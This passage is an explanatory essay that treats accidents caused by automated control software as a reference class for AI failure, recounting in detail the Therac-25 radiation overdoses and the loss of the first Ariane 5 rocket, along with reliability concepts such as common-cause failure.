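# Accidents caused by automated control software as a reference class for AI failure

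## The comparison and the terms it needs

Control software is software whose output directly drives a machine, a vehicle or a market order, without a person approving each action. It sets up the beam in some radiation therapy machines, steers rockets, sends orders to stock exchanges and moves control surfaces on airliners. Its accidents are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe sometimes start from how often earlier technologies failed disastrously. Many of those earlier failures began when something physical broke. Programs and AI models have no parts that crack or corrode, and any flaw in one is present in every copy. This is the main reason to think control software is a closer comparison than hardware. The main reason to doubt it is that programmers write control software to a specification, while developers train an AI model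 on large amounts of data and cannot simply tell from the result how it will behave.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer who starts with the accidents of drivers in the customer's city and then narrows the set by age or type of car.

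The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class per unit of exposure, such as a flight, a machine or a year. The unit matters because ten accidents among a hundred machines and ten accidents in a million flights are very different records. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. Dividing that count by the number of years it spans gives a base rate.

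Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from AI systems more capable than people, and cites research on forecasting to justify starting with past cases instead of the details of the new one. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that most people judge very small probabilities badly, so a historical frequency at least gives them an estimate in roughly the right range.

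Every new case belongs to many classes at once, and the classes have different base rates. Freitas-Groff used proposed threats of human extinction, the arrival of a more intelligent species, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, defective consumer products, and the AI systems of the time, but not control software. Depending on how these classes are interpreted and combined, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 comes out between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Estimates within a single class can vary even more. For products with a serious defect, they ranged from about two in ten billion to 58.5 per cent, depending on which product and which kind of defect were counted.

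Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts the criticism but doesn't consider it fatal, since some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that human extinction through AI has no reference class and that mass-casualty accidents in particular are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They concede that this is a matter of degree, that no forecast has a single correct class, and that past catastrophes can offer qualitative lessons. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to numerical estimates of extinction risk. It applies less to more modest questions, such as how often software acting without approval does serious harm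 that its testers did not foresee, though applying the answer to AI still requires an argument.

According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot settle which class is right for an individual case. They can therefore help an insurer set premiums for thousands of drivers, but not determine the right class for the first catastrophe from a new technology.

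### What the four main cases have in common

Most of the detailed evidence comes from four accidents or series of accidents: the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine between 1985 and 1987, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the uncontrolled orders that caused heavy losses at the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019.

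The four systems differ in kind. The medical machine treated one patient after another at an operator's command. The rocket flew once, with nobody aboard. The trading system handled money and could not physically injure anyone. The airliner's software was one of many automatic functions, and the two pilots could in principle counteract it. Exposure is also measured in different units (treatments, launches, trading days and flights), so simply adding the four cases together would not give a meaningful rate.

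All four count as control software because the program's output took effect unless somebody stopped it. A person may be present, and may have started the process, without approving each thing the software then does. The boundary is not always sharp. A NASA study presented in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) lists a radiation therapy planning program in Panama City that could double the dose depending on whether the operator drew the treatment region clockwise or counterclockwise. Fifteen patients died. The program calculated the dose but did not deliver it, so it falls just outside the definition, although it caused the same kind of harm as the Therac-25.

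### Parts that break and programs that are wrong from the start

A random hardware failure occurs when a physical part breaks or wears out. Engineers can measure how often this happens by observing many copies of the part. If they run a thousand pumps for a year and count the ones that stop, the count is a fair guide to how many of the next thousand will stop under the same conditions. For a simple system, they can calculate the overall failure rate from the records of its parts.

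A design fault is a mistake that is present in every copy of a system from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish the fault, which is the cause, from the failure, which is the moment when the system stops delivering correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years, unchanged, until an input triggers it.

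Software can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that the phrase is meaningless in one sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but the program receives a stream of inputs that is partly random. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, makes the same distinction. Failure is certain once the triggering combination of input and internal state occurs, and only the timing of that combination is random.

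A fault that few inputs trigger can still pose a significant risk over a whole flight. If each input has a probability p of triggering the fault, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a flight computer reads its sensors ten times a second and one reading in a million triggers a fault. It takes 36,000 readings in an hour, so the chance of failure within that hour is about 3.5 per cent.

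That calculation assumes that p stays the same, but p depends on the conditions of use as much as on the program. A system's operational profile is the range and frequency of conditions it meets in real use, as opposed to in tests. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed quantifying this profile so that developers could concentrate testing where use would be heaviest. If the profile changes, the failure rate can change even if the code stays the same. Prokop lists a 2007 case in which F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the 180th meridian, a risk that no number of flights on one side of it could have measured. The weather was clear, and the fighters followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

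Some design faults are slips, where the programmer wrote something other than what the specification called for. Others are requirements errors, where the software does what it was specified to do but the specification is wrong or incomplete. Rushby observes that such a system may be "unsafe, though perfectly reliable". The software will pass tests that check it against its specification, and as Avižienis and colleagues point out, people may recognise the behaviour as a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

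Requirements errors are common, at least in spacecraft. Rushby cites a study by Robyn Lutz of faults that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo probes. Of the 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 3 were coding errors and 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces. Both projects had very disciplined programming, which presumably removed most coding errors before that stage, so the proportion may not hold for a trading firm or a small maker of medical devices.

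### Why a second copy may not help

Engineers' standard defence against a part that might fail is to install more than one. Suppose an aircraft carries two pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails on one flight in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, meaning that one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, the chance of both failing on the same flight is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

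If two computers replace the pumps and run the same program, they share any design fault in it. Suppose the input that triggers such a fault turns up on one flight in 10,000, and both computers receive it and fail. The pair then fails once in 10,000 flights, as often as one computer alone and 10,000 times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates suggests. When several supposedly redundant units fail for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure.

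Most real systems fall between the two extremes. Butler and Finelli write the chance of a joint failure as the product of the separate chances plus a correction, which is zero only when the failures are independent. Even a small correction can be much larger than the product. If 1 in 100 of each pump's failures came from something that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, the pair would fail about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often as independent pumps.

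In Butler and Finelli's example, three separately written programs vote once a second, and each is wrong one time in a million. The system fails when at least two are wrong at the same time. If their errors are independent, the chance of failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but not for design faults, which come from human reasoning rather than physical wear.

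Rushby mentions a weapons system that shows how wrong such a calculation can be. Releasing a weapon required many independent code sequences, and the analysis put the chance of accidental authorisation below one in 2⁴²⁹, which is effectively zero. But because of how the program compared the codes, a single processor bit stuck at zero would have made every comparison succeed.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a more recent case. In June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei and lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost at once. This disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. The same software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other report of the problem. Judged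 by that base rate, the software was excellent, but three computers gave no more protection against this particular fault than one would have.

Identical copies can sometimes help against design faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that most faults left in large, complex programs become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and can be very hard to reproduce. Returning the program to an earlier state and running it again may therefore avoid the fault, but not if the same input triggers it every time.

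Wrong commands are also harder to detect than a crash. A simple timer can detect a crash because the computer stops sending signals. A computer that sends wrong commands keeps sending signals, and comparing its output with a second computer's won't reveal the error if both run the same program. Prokop considers adding an independent monitoring program, but notes that the monitor may be the one that is wrong.

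### Three questions and the evidence on them

How much of this carries over to AI depends on how often control software causes serious accidents (per flight, per machine or per year), why testing before those accidents failed to find the faults, and how closely AI failures resemble those of control software.

The evidence varies in quality. Accident investigations can trace the causes of one accident in great detail, but they can't establish how often such accidents happen. Collections of incidents provide counts, but these depend on who reported what and often lack a figure for exposure. Reliability theory can show exactly how much failure-free testing establishes, but only under assumptions that a real system may not meet. Experiments in which several programmers or AI models attempt the same task can measure directly whether their mistakes coincide, though the tasks are usually much smaller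 than writing an aircraft's software. Reports of what AI systems have done in use and under test bear most directly on the third question, but they cover only a few years.

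## Accident investigations: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated tumours with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government corporation, built it, and hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from regulators' files, letters and lawsuits.

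### Two beams and one turntable

For tumours near the surface, the machine used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread it to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. If that current reached a patient without the target and filter in the way, the dose would be enormous.

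The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to suit the chosen mode. A third position held only a mirror, and a light shone along the beam's path so the operator could line up the patient. Nobody expected a beam in that position, so it had no instrument to measure one.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had the same two modes. It was an older machine with a computer added for convenience, and it kept its hardware interlocks, which prevented the beam from switching on when something was out of place. Independent circuits also monitored how the beam was spread. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, replacing many of the interlocks with software checks.

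A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from code for an earlier model, the Therac-6. Several tasks ran at once and passed information through shared variables, but almost nothing in the program ensured that they read and changed those variables in the right order.

### A hazard analysis without software faults

AECL carried out a hazard analysis of the Therac-25 in March 1983. In a hazard analysis, engineers study how a system could cause harm, and how severe and likely each harm is, before the system goes into use. AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the simpler failures that could cause it and gives each failure a probability.

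AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. Its fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) that the computer would select the wrong beam energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (four in a billion) that it would select the wrong mode. AECL justified neither number. If the second was a chance per treatment, it implied one wrong selection in 250 million treatments. At best, these figures covered random hardware failures, not design faults in the software that the machine relied on for nearly all of its safety.

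### Three injuries that AECL did not trace to software

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having electron treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery. She felt intense heat when the beam came on. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her shoulder and arm. Still asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL still didn't investigate.

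The second overdose happened on 26 July in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", and the same thing kept happening until the machine had stopped five times. Pressing "P" after a stop like this was standard practice. Serious errors required a full reset, but a single key restarted the treatment after a "pause", and pauses were common. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An AECL technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

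AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the switches that detect the turntable's position, and found that a single bad signal could make the computer misread that position. It changed the design so that the computer could tolerate the failure of any one switch, and added a software check that the turntable was moving properly. It then told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet in its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could not be sure of the cause.

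Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL multiplied a switch's probability of failure, typically about one in 100,000, by those of other interlocks. This would treat the failures as independent, which may be sound for switches, but it leaves out any fault in the program that reads them, and such a fault probably caused the accident.

The Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and the regulator requested one too. AECL did not install it at the time.

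In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, it replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the patient in Hamilton. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed in an overdose partly because of the claimed improvement in safety. That claim rested on an unfounded number, and the staff's belief in it helped keep them from recognizing evidence that could have refuted it. The patient survived, after skin grafts, with a minor disability.

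### Tyler and the eight-second fault

The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before anything serious went wrong. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and moved the cursor up to change the entry to "e". She pressed return to move through the remaining fields and switched on the beam. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

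The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam came on again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not hear or see him. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The display showed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The patient died of complications from the overdose five months later.

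Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible, and the two suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found no such problem, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man for skin cancer on his face. The same message appeared, and the man died on 1 May.

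This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to trigger it at will, and AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until he told them that the edits had to be made quickly.

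The fault, as Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's own description, worked like this:

1. The operator completes the prescription and the cursor reaches the bottom line of the screen. The program marks data entry as complete, and the mark stays in place even if the cursor moves back up.
2. One task reads the mode, which is still X-rays, and selects the beam settings for it. It then adjusts the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
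3. The operator moves the cursor up, changes X-rays to electrons and returns to the bottom line before the eight seconds are over.
4. The program looks for such changes only while a particular flag is on. A delay routine runs several times during those eight seconds but turns the flag off at the end of its first run, so the program misses any later change.
5. A different task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
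6. The first task finishes with the magnets, finds data entry marked as complete and lets the treatment go ahead. Nothing in the program compares the beam settings with the position of the turntable.

The patient therefore received the strong X-ray current with neither the target nor the filter in its path. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several simultaneous activities happens first. AECL's description left some questions open, as Leveson and Turner note, but the people who repeated the keystrokes produced the overdose again.

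On 15 April AECL told users by letter to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger, and on 2 May it declared the machine defective. In September AECL told the FDA that its planned changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

### Yakima and the counter that returned to zero

Hospitals had not yet received those changes when the sixth overdose occurred, again in Yakima, on 17 January 1987. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command that should have moved it back. When he turned on the beam, the console showed no dose and the machine paused, so he pressed "P" to try again. AECL later estimated that the two attempts had delivered 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

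The fault was different from the one in Tyler. During preparation, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. Another task checked the turntable only if this variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner say the accident happened because the operator gave the "set" command at precisely that moment. The full beam came on with only the mirror in its way.

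AECL checked the hardware for a week before it examined the software and found the fault. It made a simple repair, changing the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of incrementing it. This time AECL warned users within nine days. One of its managers told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this accident too.

The FDA was no longer willing to rely on software repairs. In February 1987, one of its directors wrote that the agency couldn't find every way the program might fail and that other serious faults might remain. American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until more complete corrections were made. The final plan, in July, included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. These could prevent an overdose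 even if the software still had undiscovered faults.

### How many patients died

Leveson and Turner give no total for deaths or serious injuries, but their case histories connect three deaths to overdoses. The two men in Tyler clearly died from the radiation. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April 1987 of complications related to the overdose. His family argued that the overdose had shortened his life, and the case ended in a settlement.

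Class slides on Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on system safety, also count three deaths. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) counts four, probably by including the patient in Hamilton, who died in November 1985. Her autopsy, however, found that she died of cancer, and that she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation if she had lived. Three is therefore the better-supported count, though there is some doubt about how much the overdose contributed to the third death.

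### Why testing missed both faults

AECL's quality assurance manager told hospital users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL did a little of its software testing on a simulator and most of it on the complete machine. It told the FDA that it had no single test plan for the software.

Hours of ordinary use were unlikely to reveal either fault. The Tyler fault occurred only when an operator made a particular correction within eight seconds. The operator there had become faster with experience, which changed the pattern of use. A cautious tester could have entered thousands of prescriptions without triggering it.

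If each "set" command had an independent one-in-256 chance of coinciding with a zero in the counter, a tester who gave the command 100 times would still have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault. The real chance of coinciding with zero must have been smaller, or clinics would probably have seen many more overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, concluded in 1987 that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment, and that designers therefore had to keep such errors from causing catastrophic results.

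More varied use exposed the fault that killed two patients in Tyler, though nobody recognised it at the time. At the University of Chicago, students trained on a Therac-20, which contained the same fault. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the shutdowns to the unusual ways beginners edited the screen. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

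AECL might have had an earlier warning. Its quality control manager testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem twice in 1985 and believed each time that it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether the problem was related to the deaths.

After the accidents, AECL commissioned an outside inspection of the code and produced a new safety analysis, which did include software. Based on the machine's past performance, the analysis assigned every kind of software event the same failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning a single rate to every possible failure of a car. The inspection was more useful. The consultant found no improper behaviour in the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not establish much confidence in it, and AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

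### What the documents leave open

No authority officially investigated the accidents, according to *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner had no access to detailed information on how AECL developed and managed the software, and inferred most of it from correspondence and testimony. The programmer left AECL in 1986 and never gave a deposition. AECL employees who testified in one lawsuit could not describe his training. Some of the documents are not public, so other researchers cannot check every detail.

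These sources document well what AECL told hospitals and regulators, because the letters survive, and also the Tyler fault, which both Hager and AECL reproduced. The cause of the second Yakima accident is fairly certain, though investigators never managed to recreate the accident on the machine. The evidence is not enough to identify a particular fault behind the first three overdoses. Miller thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident, but this is based on a resemblance between the two. The doses are also uncertain, because different clinics got very different results when they simulated the faults.

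There may have been more overdoses than the six documented. Until 1990, American law did not require hospitals to report such injuries to manufacturers or the FDA. A study by the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Six is therefore a minimum, as is any rate of overdoses per machine calculated from it.

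### Coding errors as the exception

The Therac-25 overdoses are among the best-known software accidents, but the faults behind them were not typical. Leveson and Turner call the case "fairly unique" because it involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents came from requirements errors. Better programming might have prevented both known Therac-25 faults, but it would not prevent requirements errors.

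They also argue that the particular coding errors mattered less than the decision to let a single software error become catastrophic. The Therac-20 supports this argument, since it had one of the same errors and injured nobody. For anyone using the case as a comparison, this means that the frequency of harm depends on the other safeguards between the program and the person as well as on the frequency of software faults.

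In *The Therac-25*, a review written three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found that much of the engineering practice behind them was still in use. Audit trails, which record what a system did, had become common but often held too much data for anyone to spot a problem in time. Companies were still replacing hardware protection with software, and most standards still focused on whether a program met its requirements rather than whether the requirements were safe. Radiation overdoses had continued, and she considered the FDA's regulation of medical software weak.

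She was most critical of numerical risk assessments. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used such an assessment to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning about how people use these assessments, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong, because her sample includes only accidents. She points instead to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions only on verifiable evidence and excludes probabilities of future events. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none in the programme since. Other changes in that period may have contributed.

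Leveson also found that engineers still trusted software because it had worked elsewhere. Much of the Therac-25's code came from earlier machines, where its faults had done no harm. She warned that a safe record in one system does not make a program safe in another.

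## Accident investigations: old code in new conditions at Ariane 5 (1996) and Knight Capital (2012)

The guidance software on the first Ariane 5 rocket came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally switched on code that it had stopped using nine years earlier. Both programs had been harmless for years but caused very large losses as soon as conditions changed.

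Unlike the Therac-25 overdoses, both accidents led to official investigations. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) draws on flight data, computers recovered from the wreckage and the source code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published the findings of its Knight investigation in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

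### From one number to the loss of a rocket

Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four research satellites. An inertial reference unit tracked the rocket's orientation and motion with laser gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the unit's own computer converted their readings into angles and velocities. The rocket's main computer used those figures to steer by swiveling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

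The flight was normal until about 36 seconds after main engine ignition, roughly 30 seconds after lift-off. Both units were still running a routine that calculated the horizontal bias, a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so at 36.7 seconds the number became too large to convert.

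Programmers can write code to handle such an error, but this conversion had no such protection. The specification required the unit to respond to every error of this type by reporting a failure, storing a record of the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. The back-up unit shut down first, and the active unit, which was running the same program, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.

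The main computer could not switch to the back-up, because the back-up had already stopped. The active unit sent it a diagnostic pattern, which it processed as flight data. It then swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the resulting force separated the boosters from the main stage. The separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed, at an altitude of about four kilometres, just over two seconds after the failed conversion.

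The board considered this chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt, and few software accidents have left such good evidence. Searchers recovered both inertial units from debris spread over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The active unit was especially useful because it had failed second, and the rocket had transmitted some of the relevant information only for the first unit to fail. The units' memory contents agreed with the source code, and a simulation using the actual flight path reproduced the failure. The computer scientist Le Lann (1996) estimated in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the accident cost about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and delayed the programme by a year.

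### A routine with no purpose in flight

The routine that produced the oversized number was useless after liftoff. It aligned the inertial unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still in a known position. In flight, it treated the rocket's movement as sensor error, so its results were meaningless.

The alignment routine was still running because of a requirement that engineers had written more than ten years before for earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the inertial units went into flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If the launch team halted the countdown in the next few seconds, a normal alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the routine continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, so that the ground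 equipment had time to take back control and the team could restart the countdown without a new alignment. This feature had been used once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its units entered flight mode three seconds before ignition, so the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the engineers of the earlier rockets had chosen 39 seconds instead of 50, the routine would have ended just before the number grew too large, and the fault might have stayed hidden.

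The project kept the routine for what the board called "commonality reasons", presumably because the partners thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson agrees that this is a sensible principle, since people often introduce errors when they change software, especially software somebody else wrote. But running an unneeded function is also risky, and she concludes that the project did not weigh the two risks properly.

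She found a similar decision behind the loss of an American Milstar satellite in 1999. The launch vehicle's guidance software contained a filter that the satellite's manufacturer had found unnecessary, but the project left it in for "consistency". An engineer then entered a wrong constant for the filter. The vehicle lost control of its roll and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

### Three unprotected variables

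Engineers had considered protecting the conversion and decided against it. Checks take up processor time, and the project wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the capacity of the inertial unit's computer. They examined every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four, reasoning that the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had a physical limit or would stay well below the maximum.

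On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed below the maximum because that rocket could not gain horizontal velocity fast enough in the first 40 seconds. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data, and the source code contained no explanation of why they were unprotected. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave them that way. They had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. Leveson calls this a very strange decision and notes that the board gave no reason for it.

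Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argue in *Put it in the contract* that the real mistake was to reuse a module without a precise statement of the conditions it needed. The 16-bit limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of one document, but not in the code. An engineer who read only the code would not have learned that the module depended on the rocket's horizontal speed.

Colin O'Halloran, who sat on the inquiry board, gave a slightly different account in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He said the company that wrote the software had originally included a guard against an oversized value, then removed it to reduce the load on the processor. According to the board's report, the engineers chose not to protect the variable. The report is the more reliable source because the board wrote it within weeks of the accident. In both accounts,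 the engineers made a deliberate choice based on a wrong belief about how large the number could become.

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, argues that the original choice was correct when the engineers made it, because their main concern was the processor's workload, and became wrong when the requirements changed. This is probably too generous, because the board found that nobody had fully understood at the time what values the variable could take after lift-off. The choice was harmless on Ariane 4, but no analysis had shown that it would be. Either way, Nuseibeh is right that a project that assesses its risks only at the start will miss the risks that later changes create.

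### Tests without the real unit or the new trajectory

Engineers tested the inertial unit rigorously, in environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. Engineers did not run it mainly because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory and so did not require the test.

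Engineers also simulated complete flights with much of the rocket's real equipment connected. They varied the atmosphere and the rocket's behaviour, and made equipment fail to see whether the system recovered. But they replaced both inertial units with software models. These models simulated how the units should behave and did not contain the mistakes in their actual program, so the simulations could not reveal the fault. A few other tests connected a real unit to the main computer, but they covered only the electrical connections and basic communication.

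The project had originally planned to include the real units in the flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992. The facility could not generate precise enough test signals, its simulation advanced in steps of six milliseconds while the unit worked in steps of one, and engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. The project also argued that the unit's own tests had already fully qualified it, which was wrong because those tests had left out Ariane 5's trajectory. The board thought it would have been better to accept a less accurate simulation that included the real unit.

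Leveson warns against concluding too quickly that poor testing caused an accident. Once investigators know the fault, they can always name a test that would have found it, but it is much harder to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. Her warning has less force than usual here, because engineers did not need to suspect an oversized number in the alignment routine to see that they should test the unit on Ariane 5's planned flight path.

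The European Space Agency (ESA) accepted the findings and conceded in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the tests were not representative enough, even though the programme's tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections. It promised to run real trajectories on the unit's electronics, switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and stop the unit from shutting down its processor when it detected a fault.

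### Was it a software failure?

The board thought the shutdown itself finally caused the loss of the flight, and it blamed the Ariane programme's bias towards guarding against random hardware failure. Shutting a unit down makes sense when one of its parts has broken. Here the oversized number came from a design fault in both units, a common-cause failure, so the shutdown rule turned off two computers whose hardware was working.

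The supplier of the unit had followed its instructions, which were based on the assumption that software is correct until shown to be faulty. The board recommended the opposite assumption and suspected that other parts of the Ariane 5 software had the same weakness. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that one person at the inquiry was relieved to hear the problem was "just the software" and not something more complicated like the engine. That person had not realised there were hundreds of thousands of lines of code to check.

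The board formally attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software of the inertial units. Le Lann, who worked at INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science, objected that this blamed the wrong people. The program converted numbers exactly as its specification required. The maximum horizontal bias depended on the physics of the flight, and nobody had given the programmers that information for the new rocket. Le Lann therefore placed the faults in system engineering, the work of establishing what a whole system must do, dividing it into components and deciding how large or fast each component must be.

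He supported this with a thought experiment in which engineers had built the conversion into an electronic circuit with the same 16-bit limit. The rocket would have failed in the same way, and investigators would have called it a hardware design error. He argued that neither the software label nor the hardware label identifies the cause, because the outcome is the same whether a program or a circuit does the conversion.

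Le Lann's second complaint was about the rocket's redundancy, which the board's report described as considerable. He called two identical units the weakest arrangement imaginable and pointed out that ten identical units would also have failed. He thought engineers should either prove that a design contains no such fault or install units with different designs. He also criticised the main computer, which could not recognise that the data it received made no sense.

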